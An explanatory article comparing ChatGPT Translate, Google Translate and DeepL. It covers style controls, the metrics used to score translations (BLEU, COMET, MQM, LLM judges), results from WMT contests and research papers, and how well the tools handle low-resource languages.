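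| Prompt | Naturalness | Fidelity to the source |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 4.61 | 5.10 |
| Communicative | 4.94 | 4.94 |
| Semantic | 4.52 | 5.18 |

GPT-4o's translations became more natural but less faithful when it was asked for natural language, and more faithful but less natural when it was asked to keep to the meaning. The differences are small, and the two professional annotators who checked the scoring agreed with each other only moderately. The communicative prompt, which asks for natural language, doesn't always produce it. With that prompt, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 0.35 points for fidelity and also became slightly less natural.

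Most of the models' plain translations were closer to the semantic version than to the communicative one. If the page's model behaves the same way, the translation in the second box is already the more literal kind, and pressing "more fluent" makes it less literal.

An LLM judge that can't see the style instruction may count a requested change as an error. In tests by Merx and colleagues, following the instruction raised the French score for meaning by 2.4 points when the judge could see it, but lowered the score by 2.3 when the judge saw only the source text and the translation. The researchers had no human scores to show which result was right. The automatic metric COMET also tended to give the adapted versions lower scores, especially in informal writing. Like the judge without the instruction, a reader who receives a restyled translation can't tell which changes the sender asked for.

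This problem arises in business letters. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) compared five English emails with Japanese translations made with three prompts, and a Japanese coder labelled the politeness devices in each. According to the paper, Japanese writers often put a brief apology before a request, or a modest phrase such as "although I am still inexperienced". An LLM that adapts an English email well might therefore add an apology that the sender never wrote. A Japanese reader would probably see it as routine courtesy, but a sender in a dispute about a late delivery might not want to apologise.

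### Style controls in other translators

DeepL already had a formality setting. Its help pages describe an automatic mode, which follows the formality of the source text, and formal and informal modes, which paying subscribers can choose instead. The setting covers ten languages, including French, German, Polish and Vietnamese, with a separate choice between plain and polite for Japanese. DeepL says the setting determines the pronouns and related words. In German, "Thank you for using DeepL Pro!" becomes "Vielen Dank, dass Sie DeepL Pro verwenden!" in formal mode and "Danke, dass du DeepL Pro benutzt!" in informal mode, so the thanks and the verb change along with the pronoun.

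A switch like this can do much less than an instruction to ChatGPT. It would not turn the order for the report into a polite question, and it has no setting for a child reader. But it is less likely to change what the text says, and it works on the translation page itself. Someone who only needs the right form of "you" across a long document may well prefer it.

DeepL Write, DeepL's tool for improving a text, also offers styles close to OpenAI's presets. DeepL lists simple, business, academic and casual styles, the last of which OpenAI left out. The paid version already had the business, academic and casual styles in April 2024, but only for English and German, according to The Next Web's *DeepL launches AI writing assistant for businesses trained on its own LLM* (2024).

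Companies could build the same kind of control into their own software. Amazon Translate lets developers request formal or informal language and reports when the target language doesn't support the setting, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud business. XTM Cloud, a platform for professional translators, lets users apply DeepL's setting to a whole project, according to XTM's *DeepL Translator*.

Google was working on its own style controls before OpenAI's page appeared. On 13 January 2026, the day before the first report of ChatGPT Translate, Android Authority's *Google Translate wants to give you more control with alternative translations* (2026) described a hidden "Show alternatives" button in the Android app. The button offered three other translations, which could differ in emphasis or formality.

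Google released the alternatives on 26 February, in its phone apps in the United States and India, and promised them for the web. Sheets's *Get more context and understand translations more deeply with new AI-powered updates* (2026) describes tips on when to use each phrase, an "understand" button that explains the differences, and an "ask" button for questions such as how people in a particular country would say something. Slator's *Google Updates Translate with AI-Powered Context and Interactive Features* (2026) describes this as a move from a single result towards a tool more like an assistant. Slator had described OpenAI's page the same way in January. Google's users could do all this without leaving the translator, which avoided the jump that Neowin disliked.

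By October, Google also appeared to be preparing "Smart assist", which would tidy up spoken input before translating it, including by removing filler words (Schenck, 2026, *Google Translate could soon get its own version of Gboard's Rambler*). This should help a traveller who stumbles over a question. For an interpreter's client whose hesitation means something, it would carry the same risk as OpenAI's fluency preset, except that the hesitation would be lost before translation began.

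## How accurate is it beside Google Translate and DeepL?

The published tests do not show that OpenAI's translation page is more or less accurate than Google Translate for ordinary text in major languages. Journalists each tried a few sentences on the page. Researchers ran much larger tests, but on OpenAI's models rather than the page. The tools' rankings in those larger tests often depend on the scoring method.

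### Tests of the page itself

TechRadar's *I tested ChatGPT Translate against Google Translate* compares the two tools on three short English texts. A couple of friends who spoke other languages helped check the results.

The slang sentence to be translated into Spanish was "I'm gonna bounce once I grab some grub". Google Translate wrote "Me voy en cuanto coma algo" ("I'm leaving as soon as I eat something"). ChatGPT Translate wrote "Me voy a ir en cuanto agarre algo de comer", which keeps the idea of grabbing some food. TechRadar thought this was closer to the original, though both would work in conversation. Neither translation uses words as slangy as "bounce" or "grub", and "agarrar" in this sense is more common in Latin America than in Spain.

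The German test produced the clearest difference. It used a sentence of business jargon about aligning expectations early "to mitigate downstream scope creep". Scope creep is the gradual, unplanned growth of a project.

| Version | Wording | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| English source | "scope creep" | Gradual growth of the project |
| ChatGPT Translate | "Umfangsänderungen" | Changes of scope |
| Google Translate | "Ausweitung des Projektumfangs" | Expansion of the project's scope |

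ChatGPT Translate's "change of scope" lost the point of the warning, because a change can also make a project smaller. Google's version conveyed that the project grows, but not that it grows gradually. Leaving "scope creep" in English would have been safer than either translation, since German project teams often use the English term. Both tools also translated "mitigate" as "vermeiden" ("avoid"), which is stronger than the English.

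The third text was a literary paragraph about a rainy visit to Paris, translated into French. At the end, the city seems to pause long enough for the narrator "to notice it". ChatGPT Translate kept "notice", while Google changed it to "admire". But Google used the natural French phrase "hors du temps" ("outside time"), where ChatGPT Translate had the literal and rather odd "quitté le temps" ("left time"). Readers could reasonably prefer Google's paragraph for its style or ChatGPT's for its more exact meaning.

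TechRadar also translated the results back into English to compare them with the originals. This can mislead, because the second translation can also change the wording. For instance, the French "odeur" can mean "smell" or "scent", so if "scent" comes back as "smell", the French translation may still have been accurate.

TechRadar found no major reason to choose one tool over the other. It slightly preferred Google, which was perhaps a second faster and which it considered more precise and briefer. However, Google's German sentence was the longer of the two.

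Digit's comparison of ChatGPT and Google Translate included two English expressions that are easy to mistranslate into Hindi. One was "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine, and Hindi has a different word for each ("saras" and "kren"). The other was "break a leg", which wishes a performer luck and makes no sense when translated word for word. Both are fair tests of whether a tool takes context into account. But "break a leg" is one of the best-known English idioms, so a tool that translates it correctly could easily fail on a rarer one.

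Testing a handful of sentences can't show much about which tool is more accurate. If two equally good tools are compared on three sentences, with no ties, there is a one-in-four chance that the same tool will do better on all three by luck alone. Serious errors are even easier to miss. A tool that gets one sentence in 20 badly wrong has an 86% chance of translating three sentences without such an error.

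### How researchers score a translation

Researchers use hundreds or thousands of sentences, which makes luck less of a problem. They then need a way to score all those translations.

BLEU is an old and still common automatic metric. It compares a translation with a reference, which is a translation that a person has written. It counts how many of the translation's single words also occur in the reference, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. If $p_1$ to $p_4$ are those four shares, the score is

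$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \times b \times (p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4)^{1/4}$$

The factor $b$ is 1 unless the translation is shorter than the reference, in which case it lowers the score.

Suppose the reference is "The director moved the meeting to Friday morning". These are the scores for two other translations of the same foreign sentence:

| Translation | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
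| "The director moved the meeting to Monday morning" | 7/8 | 5/7 | 4/6 | 3/5 | 71 |
| "The director rescheduled the meeting for Friday morning" | 6/8 | 3/7 | 0/6 | 0/5 | 0 |

The translation with the wrong day scores 71, and the correct one scores 0. Researchers add up the counts over a whole test, so one sentence can't distort the score this much. But such metrics still penalise correct translations with different wording, which *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) calls a severe limitation. A version called spBLEU does the same calculation on pieces of words, which helps with languages that don't put spaces between words.

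COMET is trained on people's ratings of translations. It turns the source text, the translation and the reference into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and uses them to predict the rating a person would give. It should therefore treat "moved" and "rescheduled" as nearly the same. But "Monday" and "Friday" also appear in very similar sentences, so COMET may not lower the score enough when a translation gives the wrong day. Almaghout and colleagues add that metrics of this kind work less well on languages and types of text they were not trained on, and that their scores are hard to explain. Two related metrics, XCOMET and COMETKiwi, can score a translation without a reference.

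The most careful method is to have experts mark the errors. Under a scheme called MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), a professional translator marks each error and records its type and severity. A major error usually costs 5 points, a minor one 1 point and a punctuation error 0.1. Critical errors, such as text that isn't a translation at all, generally cost 25, according to Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?*

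Translators might score ChatGPT Translate's German sentence differently. One might mark "Umfangsänderungen" as a major error and "vermeiden" as a minor one, for a penalty of 6. Another might assume that any project manager would understand, and mark both as minor, for a penalty of 2. If both give Google's sentence a 1-point penalty for "vermeiden", they agree that Google did better, but one finds a gap of 5 points and the other a gap of 1.

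Accuracy scores also depend on who rates the translations. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) re-evaluated ten entries from the 2020 contest at WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, which compares translation systems every year. Crowd workers had originally rated the Chinese-to-English translations, and a mix of researchers and translators had rated the English-to-German ones. When professionals marked the errors under MQM, their scores correlated weakly with the original ratings, and they ranked the human translations first by a large margin.

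Even trained raters disagree a great deal. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Tencent, ten professional annotators scored 651 translations between Chinese and English on a scale of 0 to 100. Their scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. On average, an annotator given two translations of the same text picked the one experts had rated higher in 54.7% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing.

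Many researchers now ask an LLM to score translations, often with a set of instructions called GEMBA. *Hy-MT3* reports how closely different scoring methods matched human judgments in WMT's 2026 contest. Each figure averages agreement on single passages and on whole systems across eight translation directions, and 1 would be perfect agreement.

| Scorer | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model | 0.828 |
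| chrF (overlap of letters) | 0.746 |
| COMET | 0.736 |
| spBLEU | 0.725 |
| XCOMET | 0.681 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.575 |

The LLM did best by a clear margin. COMET did no better than a simple count of overlapping letters, and XCOMET and COMETKiwi did worse. One likely reason is that developers now train their systems to score well on this kind of metric, so a high score means less than it did when COMET was new.

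LLMs used to judge translations also make mistakes. Zhan and colleagues found that models that reason before they answer, including DeepSeek-R1, tended to overestimate quality, but also marked errors in translations that human annotators considered error-free. Almaghout and colleagues found LLMs particularly weak at spotting minor errors, which are often the only difference between two good translations.

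### GPT-5 and Google Translate on the same sentences

Shang and colleagues, whose open translation models came up earlier, also tested GPT-5 and Google Translate on the same sentences in 46 languages. Users thought they had found GPT-5 behind OpenAI's page, so this is probably the large test that best reflects the page as it was in January 2026.

Their results are easy to misread, because each cell of their table has two numbers, and these mean different things for the two sets of sentences. For WMT24++, which takes its English texts from WMT's 2024 contest, the numbers are XCOMET and COMETKiwi, both without a reference. For FLORES+, a set of sentences with professional translations in many languages, they are spBLEU and COMET. These are the averages for translation out of English:

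| Test and metric | Google Translate | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT24++, XCOMET | 83.29 | 84.86 | 85.03 |
| WMT24++, COMETKiwi | 80.46 | 82.10 | 81.70 |
| FLORES+, spBLEU | 42.90 | 38.42 | 42.42 |
| FLORES+, COMET | 89.86 | 89.86 | 90.35 |

GPT-5 scores about 1.6 points higher than Google Translate on both WMT24++ metrics, 4.5 points lower on spBLEU, and the same on COMET. Google's higher spBLEU score shows that its wording was closer to the reference translations. Since the COMET scores were equal on the same sentences, GPT-5 may have chosen different words that were just as good.

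Shang and colleagues write that recent LLMs such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 surpass Google Translate in most translation directions, but for GPT-5 this is true only on WMT24++. On FLORES+, GPT-5's averages don't beat Google's on either metric for translation into English, into Chinese or from Chinese.

The averages also hide differences between languages. Han and colleagues give WMT24++ scores by language. Of six target languages, GPT-5 was ahead of Google Translate on both metrics in Azerbaijani, Bengali, Bulgarian, Catalan and Czech, while Google was ahead in Arabic. The gap was largest in Bengali, where GPT-5 scored 82.14 on XCOMET and Google scored 76.65.

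But the same results give a reason to distrust these metrics. Han and colleagues trained their own 12-billion-parameter model using automatic metrics as the reward, and it scored 90.08 on XCOMET for Czech, well above GPT-5's 86.08. The higher score probably reflects that training more than better Czech translation.

The test sentences may also be too easy. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026), in *North Small Translate*, had people mark errors in one strong system's translations of texts from two WMT contests. They found at least one major error in 15.8% of passages from the 2024 texts (7.6% in French) and 24.0% of those from the 2026 texts. The comparison is rough because slightly different groups marked the two sets, in different months. Still, the researchers argue that when major errors are this rare, differences in XCOMET scores mostly come from its bias toward certain wording. That could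 easily explain a 1.6-point lead on WMT24++.

### DeepL and newer OpenAI models

Kocmi and colleagues at Cohere, a Canadian AI company, present the company's translation model in a paper that also tests DeepL and Google Translate on the texts from WMT's 2026 contest. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the translations, scoring accuracy and fluency separately. The only OpenAI model tested was GPT-OSS 120B, a small model that anyone can download, so the results provide little evidence about ChatGPT.

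| System | WMT 2026 texts, LLM judge | WMT24++, XCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere's North Small Translate | 83.6 | 80.6 |
| DeepL NextGen | 81.4 | 81.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 72.3 | 76.6 |
| Google Translate | 68.2 | 80.8 |

The gap between DeepL and Google Translate is 1 point on WMT24++, but on the newer texts DeepL is 13 points ahead. Google also falls from well above GPT-OSS to below it. The texts and the scorer both changed, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The LLM judge is probably the better scorer, because such judges agreed much more closely with people in 2026.

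The newer texts may also have been unfair to Google Translate. WMT (2026) told participants that each text would come with instructions, such as to use a formal voice or particular terms, and that ignoring them would count as an error. Google Translate's ordinary service only translates the text it receives and was not built to follow instructions. If the judge took the instructions into account, Google Translate would have lost points for not following them.

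This can't explain all of Google's low score, though. In a separate test by Kocmi and colleagues, the systems received a list of required terms, and DeepL used the right term 47.8% of the time, Google 38.1% and GPT-OSS 83.8%. DeepL evidently made little use of instructions either, yet it scored far higher than Google on the 2026 texts. Its lead was similar in European languages (82.3 to 68.0) and in those of the Middle East and Asia (80.0 to 68.4).

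DeepL also did best on long documents. Kocmi and colleagues gave each system about 9,900 words of English in one request, for translation into nine languages. DeepL scored 56.5 on XCOMET and Google Translate 21.3. The researchers could not tell whether DeepL splits up long texts before translating them, which would help the customer without making the underlying model better.

The Cohere paper discloses that its lead author also helps to organise the WMT contest. Cohere finished building its model before the contest texts came out, which limits the advantage this role could give. The role has little bearing on the gap between DeepL and Google, since Cohere sells neither product.

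*Hy-MT3* tests a much newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on 20 language pairs from the same 2026 contest. It includes Microsoft Translator but not Google Translate or DeepL. Tencent scored every system twice, once with its own method, which averages the scores of two Chinese LLMs, and once with GEMBA, using GPT-OSS 120B as the judge.

| System | Tencent's method | GEMBA |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.57 | 83.46 |
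| GPT-6.1 Sol | 89.49 | 81.73 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.19 | 81.27 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.10 | 79.19 |
| Microsoft Translator | 66.53 | 66.96 |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ranks first, but it was also one of the two judges in Tencent's method. Its lead over GPT-6.1 Sol shrinks from 3.1 points to 1.7 under GEMBA, where an OpenAI model was the judge. Differences of a few points between LLMs may therefore depend on the choice of judge. Microsoft Translator scores 15 to 23 points below GPT-6.1 Sol, a gap too large for the choice of judge to explain.

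On the easier FLORES sentences, Microsoft Translator was only 4 to 6 points behind GPT-6.1 Sol in language pairs that include English. DeepL and Google show a similar pattern. Most of these tools translate plain encyclopedia sentences well and differ more on harder texts.

All four LLMs in the table reasoned before answering. OpenAI's page translated while the user was still typing, which leaves little time for reasoning, so GPT-6.1 Sol's score is a better guide to translations in a paid ChatGPT conversation than to those on the page.

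*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked the contest's entries with another automatic method. GPT-5.5, which is older than GPT-6.1 Sol, was consistently near the top, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had an average rank of 10.5. No human ratings were available to check this ranking against.

Software produced all of these 2026 scores. The contest also had human raters, who were to compare different translations of the same text. The organisers presented their findings in Budapest in November 2026, according to the programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26*. They had planned to include fewer commercial models than in 2025, so the human results may cover OpenAI's models in only some language pairs.

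### A cybersecurity text in Croatian

*Is AI Better at Translating Specialized Language than NMT?* (Richter and Vrgoč, 2026) compares ChatGPT directly with Google Translate, and a person counted the errors. Richter and Vrgoč used the two tools to translate part of a NATO document on cybersecurity into Croatian, from both its English and French versions. They used GPT-5.4 and gave it no instructions beyond a request to translate. Two professional translators wrote the reference translations, and a terminologist reviewed them.

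| Measure | Google, from English | GPT-5.4, from English | Google, from French | GPT-5.4, from French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 50.42 | 40.75 | 26.89 | 31.51 |
| COMET | 95.02 | 95.71 | 92.53 | 94.67 |
| All errors | 80 | 71 | 96 | 74 |
| Wrong terms | 16 | 11 | 23 | 20 |
| Omissions | 5 | 5 | 7 | 11 |

When translating from English, Google scored almost 10 BLEU points higher than GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 made fewer errors. This is the same bias as in the director's meeting example. Google's Croatian was closer to the reference's wording, but that did not make it more correct.

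Most of the errors were in spelling, punctuation and grammar, and Richter and Vrgoč do not consider these serious. One common error was keeping the semicolons at the ends of list items, which Croatian leaves out. Excluding spelling, punctuation and grammar, Google made 35 errors when translating from English. Richter and Vrgoč report a total of 30 for GPT-5.4, but the rows of their table add up to 23, so GPT-5.4's advantage over Google may be larger than their summary suggests.

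Some of the wrong terms were also very close to the official ones, such as "sigurnost informacija" for "information security", which Croatian experts call "informacijska sigurnost". Only Google used different Croatian terms for the same thing within one text, which could confuse a reader of a technical document more than a slightly unofficial term would.

The error counts are too small to establish that GPT-5.4 is better. If errors occur independently, the difference between two counts has a standard deviation of about the square root of their sum. For 80 and 71 errors, that is about 12, so a difference of 9 could easily be chance. For translation from French, the difference is 22 and the standard deviation is 13, which is suggestive but below the usual threshold of about two standard deviations. The actual uncertainty is larger, because a tool that gets a term wrong once will often get it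 wrong again. One translator also did all the marking, though a terminologist checked it.

Any difference between the two tools on this text favored ChatGPT, so the study gives some evidence against the idea that Google Translate is safer for technical language because it is a dedicated translation service.

### Where people found a difference

The best evidence from human evaluation comes from WMT's 2025 contest. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers translations from 60 systems, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (which predates GPT-5), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and three popular online translation services. The organisers hid the services' names, calling them ONLINE-B, ONLINE-G and ONLINE-W.

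For most language pairs, raters marked the errors in each passage as minor or major and then gave the passage a score from 0 to 100. This method, called Error Span Annotation, is simpler than MQM but related to it. The table gives the average scores for five of the pairs. "Not rated" means the organisers did not choose the system for human rating.

| Language pair | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | ONLINE-B | Human translator |
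|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Estonian | 72.2 | 78.8 | 60.2 | 83.1 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 77.0 | 60.6 | 1.7 | 78.5 |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.9 | 90.3 | Not rated | 87.3 |
| English to Chinese | 84.0 | 83.8 | Not rated | 82.1 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 92.1 | 92.9 | Not rated | 90.1 |

GPT-4.1 beat ONLINE-B in the two language pairs where people rated both systems, and the differences are statistically significant. The 12-point gap in Estonian probably reflects a real difference in quality, since eight professional translators did the rating.

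ONLINE-B's Egyptian Arabic score of 1.7 out of 100 is too low to come from ordinary translation errors. The system most likely wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety that Arabic speakers share, instead of the Egyptian variety that the contest asked for. The raters agreed almost perfectly on this pair, which fits this explanation because a text entirely in the wrong variety is easy to spot. Readers who are happy with standard Arabic can learn very little from this result about which tool is more accurate.

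This pair also shows how badly automatic metrics can go wrong. Before the human rating, the organisers combined several metrics into one ranking, which put ONLINE-B slightly ahead of GPT-4.1 in Egyptian Arabic. The top entry in that ranking, a Tencent model called Shy-hunyuan-MT, scored 3.2 out of 100 with human raters. It also came first in the automatic ranking for all but one of the other language pairs, but human raters scored it considerably lower than the best systems. Its developers had used XCOMET and an LLM judge as rewards in training, which Kocmi and colleagues suggest is the reason for the gap.

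The winner between the two big LLMs depended on the language. Gemini 2.5 Pro was significantly better than GPT-4.1 from English into Estonian and Ukrainian, and GPT-4.1 was better into Egyptian Arabic. The two did not differ significantly in English to Chinese or Czech to Ukrainian. Gemini did best overall, reaching the top group in 14 of the contest's 16 language pairs.

Some of these ratings are more reliable than others. For English to Chinese, the raters' scores for the same translations had a correlation of only 0.23, compared with 0.53 for Estonian. For English to Ukrainian, raters spent an average of 0.3 seconds per English word, or about 200 words a minute. People read a single text at roughly that speed, but the raters were supposed to compare two texts and mark the errors.

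The findings paper doesn't identify ONLINE-B as Google Translate. Dranch (2025), who helped to write that paper, states in a set of slides, *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark*, that Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex scored below LLMs on every task. This can't mean that they scored below every LLM, because ONLINE-B beat Anthropic's Claude 4 in Estonian by 60.2 to 53.0. The findings paper also lists Yandex's own entry as a system built on an LLM. The slides are good evidence that the best LLMs beat the established services in this contest, but they don't give a score for Google Translate or DeepL in any language.

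The contest texts were also harder than most of what people paste into a translator. They included opinion columns, threads from the social network Mastodon, a piece of fan fiction and automatic transcripts of YouTube videos. For the news, social media and video texts, the organisers used a program to predict which passages would be difficult, and picked those. A system that leads on these texts may have a smaller lead, or none, on simpler ones such as a hotel booking.

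The evidence for a difference between an OpenAI model and an established service is therefore strongest for difficult texts translated from English into Estonian, and for texts that must be in Egyptian Arabic. Even there, the comparison is between GPT-4.1 and an unnamed service. The human rating did not cover English into Spanish or French, and English into German got only automatic scores. Those are the three pairs that TechRadar tried. Someone choosing between ChatGPT Translate, Google Translate and DeepL for one of them would learn more from testing a few of their own texts and having a fluent speaker check the results than from any of these rankings.

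## Which languages does it cover, and how well does it handle smaller ones?

Counts of the languages on OpenAI's page range from 25 to more than 50, while Google Translate lists 249. The page may have been able to translate languages missing from its menu, since the models behind ChatGPT can write in many more languages than OpenAI listed, though in some of them the results are close to useless.

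### The conflicting counts

In mid-January 2026, OpenAI advertised more than 50 languages on the page. SiliconANGLE found that only 25 worked, and PhoneArena counted 28 in the dropdown menu. Two weeks later, OpenAI put the number at 47 in a post, according to LatestLY.

OpenAI may have added three languages between the visit that found 25 and the one that found 28, or the journalists may have counted differently. For instance, the screenshot in OpenAI's post has "Portuguese (Brazil)" as the target language, and if the menu also offered European Portuguese, the two could be counted as one language or two. The rise from 28 to 47 probably means that OpenAI added languages before it announced the page.

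The figure of more than 50 is harder to explain. It might count the languages the page could detect in the first box, with the menu listing only those it would translate into. Slator's initial tests lend this some support, since they suggested that the page could handle some languages missing from the menu. But Slator didn't name those languages or say whether the page translated from them or into them.

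I doubt the detection theory, mainly because 50 is too low.

A language model needs no separate detector to read a text, and GPT-5 can keep much of a sentence's meaning when it translates into and out of Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan. A count of every language it recognises would probably be well above 50. The figure of 50 more likely described ChatGPT as a whole, like the photo and file features that OpenAI advertised on the page but visitors could not find there. Pasting in text in a few unlisted languages would have tested the theory, but none of the launch coverage describes such a test in detail.

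Google's count of 249 includes dialects, and it counts some languages, such as Punjabi, more than once because people write them in different scripts. Without those repeats, the total is 240. Even if OpenAI's highest figure was right, ChatGPT Translate had only about a fifth as many languages as Google Translate.

### What it means to support a language

Google lists a language when it has decided its system is good enough to offer to the public, but the line between supported and unsupported languages can be unclear. In *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) found that Google's app offered Dari, a language of Afghanistan, in both directions. Google's service for developers did not list Dari, yet when they tried it, it translated from Dari but not into it.

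An LLM has no list of supported languages and will attempt any language a user names, so researchers have to decide what counts as support. Bansal and colleagues, at the University of Washington, gave each model the same sentences about the COVID-19 pandemic in 36 languages and treated fewer failures as better support. A failure was a blank answer, a statement that the model couldn't do the task, text in the wrong language, or a repeated string.

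By this standard, GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, supported all 36 languages in both directions, including Dinka, Nigerian Fulfulde and Kanuri, which neither Microsoft Translator nor Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 supported. But the standard is low, because a fluent sentence in the right language passes even if it is unrelated to the source text. Some systems scored below 5 on BLEU when translating into languages such as Dinka, and Bansal and colleagues use a scale on which anything below 10 is "almost useless". They take such scores from LLMs as a sign that the model was making things up.

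Slator's finding that unlisted languages worked is therefore not a good reason to rely on them. OpenAI hasn't said whether it chose the languages on its menu by checking quality, but if it did, a language's absence was a useful warning that translations might be poor.

### Why quality falls

The main problem is a shortage of text. Common Crawl is a huge public collection of web pages that many developers use to train LLMs. English makes up about 41% of its pages, German 6% and Fijian 0.0001%, or roughly one Fijian page for every 400,000 in English. Languages with so little digital text for a model to learn from are called low-resource.

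The text available in smaller languages may also be poor. *Nsanku* (2026), a study of Ghanaian languages, cites earlier research on word data that the tool fastText had extracted from Wikipedia. The data for Twi, which millions of Ghanaians speak, contained only 935 words. Much of the vocabulary labelled Yoruba was English, French or Arabic.

A second problem is how a model divides words into tokens. Its tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary in which common strings of letters get their own token. A common English word is often a single token, while a Khmer word may break into many small pieces. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) found that Google's tokenizer used 2.2 times as many tokens per character for Khmer as for English, and that Mistral's and NVIDIA's used 10 to 13 times as many.

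More tokens make a translation slower and more expensive, and give the model more chances to make a mistake. If the model had a 99% chance of choosing each token correctly, it would get a 10-token sentence entirely right 90% of the time, but a 40-token sentence only 67% of the time. The real difference is smaller, because the later pieces of a word are usually easy to guess from the first.

Models also sometimes write in the wrong language, usually a larger relative of the one requested. Gemma, for example, tends to write Indonesian when asked for Javanese. Bansal and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 wrote all of its Kurmanji Kurdish translations in Sorani Kurdish instead. The two differ in grammar and usually in script, so many Kurmanji readers could not read the result. Once a model has written a few words in the wrong language, the most probable next word is in that language too.

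GPT-5.4-mini did write Kurmanji, which suggests that the larger model's problem was not just a lack of Kurdish training text. The larger model may have produced the wrong variety of Kurdish. If so, a user might fix the problem by describing the variety and script in the request, which is possible in a ChatGPT conversation but not in a language menu.

### The study of token use

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, looked for a way to predict which languages a model will translate badly. Developers rarely publish how much of each language they trained on, so the researchers, at the University of Oslo, used the tokenizer as a clue. They called their measure the token activation rate:

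$$\text{TAR} = \frac{\text{number of different tokens used in a sample of the language}}{\text{number of tokens in the model's vocabulary}}$$

Their Arabic sample used 2,469 of the 151,669 tokens in the vocabulary of Qwen3 4B, a small Chinese model, or 1.63%. The idea is that a model whose developers had plenty of Arabic text would have more tokens suited to Arabic.

Qian and Scherrer tested LLMs, two versions of the neural machine translation system NLLB, and Google Translate on 22 combinations of source and target language, with 3,000 examples of each. They tested no OpenAI models. The table gives some of the COMET scores, multiplied by 100. Scores are comparable only within a column, because the texts and languages differ between columns.

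| System | English to German | English to Tamil | Khmer to English | Arabic to Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 87.78 | 90.19 | 82.40 | 79.46 |
| NLLB (54 billion parameters) | 84.30 | 87.70 | 77.73 | 79.89 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 86.93 | 89.52 | 81.96 | 78.74 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 86.86 | 90.10 | 81.29 | 77.71 |
| Tower-Plus 72B | 87.53 | 60.38 | 75.47 | 73.83 |
| Qwen3 4B | 83.79 | 67.24 | 73.54 | 66.30 |

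Google Translate had the best average score for translation out of English, into English, and between other languages. The best general LLMs were close behind, even in Tamil and Khmer. Google's lead in those two languages was clearer on BLEU (26.0 to DeepSeek's 22.5 for Khmer into English), so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Tower-Plus, an LLM with extra training on translation, nearly matched Google in German but did worse than the small Qwen3 4B in Tamil, presumably because its extra training did not include Tamil. So if OpenAI had used a specialised translation model for its page, the page would not necessarily have handled smaller languages better, and could have handled them much worse.

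Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew, the languages where many of the LLMs did badly, had low token activation rates in nearly every model. The rate correlated significantly with the COMET score (0.47 to 0.72) in every system except DeepSeek's non-reasoning mode.

This is good evidence that the rate can flag a weak language, but not that the tokens cause the weakness. Qwen3 4B and the larger Qwen3 30B share a tokenizer, so their token activation rates are the same. Yet the larger model scored 85.54 in Tamil, 18 points more, so it largely overcame the weakness with the same tokens. The rate is also only a rough guide to a language's share of the training data. In EuroLLM, an open European model whose makers published its language mix, English was 82.5% of the data and Italian 6%, but Italian had the higher rate.

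Models that reason before answering tended to write longer reasoning when the target language had a low rate. Whether this helped depended on the model. Reasoning raised Qwen3 4B's Tamil score by 10 points but lowered DeepSeek's Arabic-to-Hebrew score by 12.

### M-GATE and its round trips

M-GATE, from the language-services company RWS, does cover OpenAI's models. It tests them on 29 languages besides English, including very small ones. Finding qualified judges for so many languages is difficult, so Burkert and colleagues used round trips. A model translates an English sentence into, say, Quechua. In a separate request, with no access to the original, the same model translates the Quechua back into English. Three small LLMs then compare the two English sentences and rate from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning survived. The average rating $r$ becomes a score between 0 and 1:

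$$\text{score} = \frac{r - 1}{4}$$

In one sample sentence, the speaker denies accusing a man of lying but adds that his figures don't quite match the source documents. If the translation reads "I'm not saying he lied; the figures just don't match", the judges should give it a 3, because it loses the hint of dishonesty.

The main results use the 50 hardest of 100 such sentences. These are the scores for some OpenAI models, including GPT-5, which users thought they had identified as the model behind the page, and GPT-5.2, the newest model in ChatGPT when the page opened.

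| Language | Share of web pages | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | GPT-5.5, no reasoning | GPT-5.5, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 5.98% | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Finnish | 0.37% | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Icelandic | 0.038% | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Maltese | 0.003% | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Kinyarwanda | 0.003% | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Quechua | 0.001% | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
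| Fijian | 0.0001% | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

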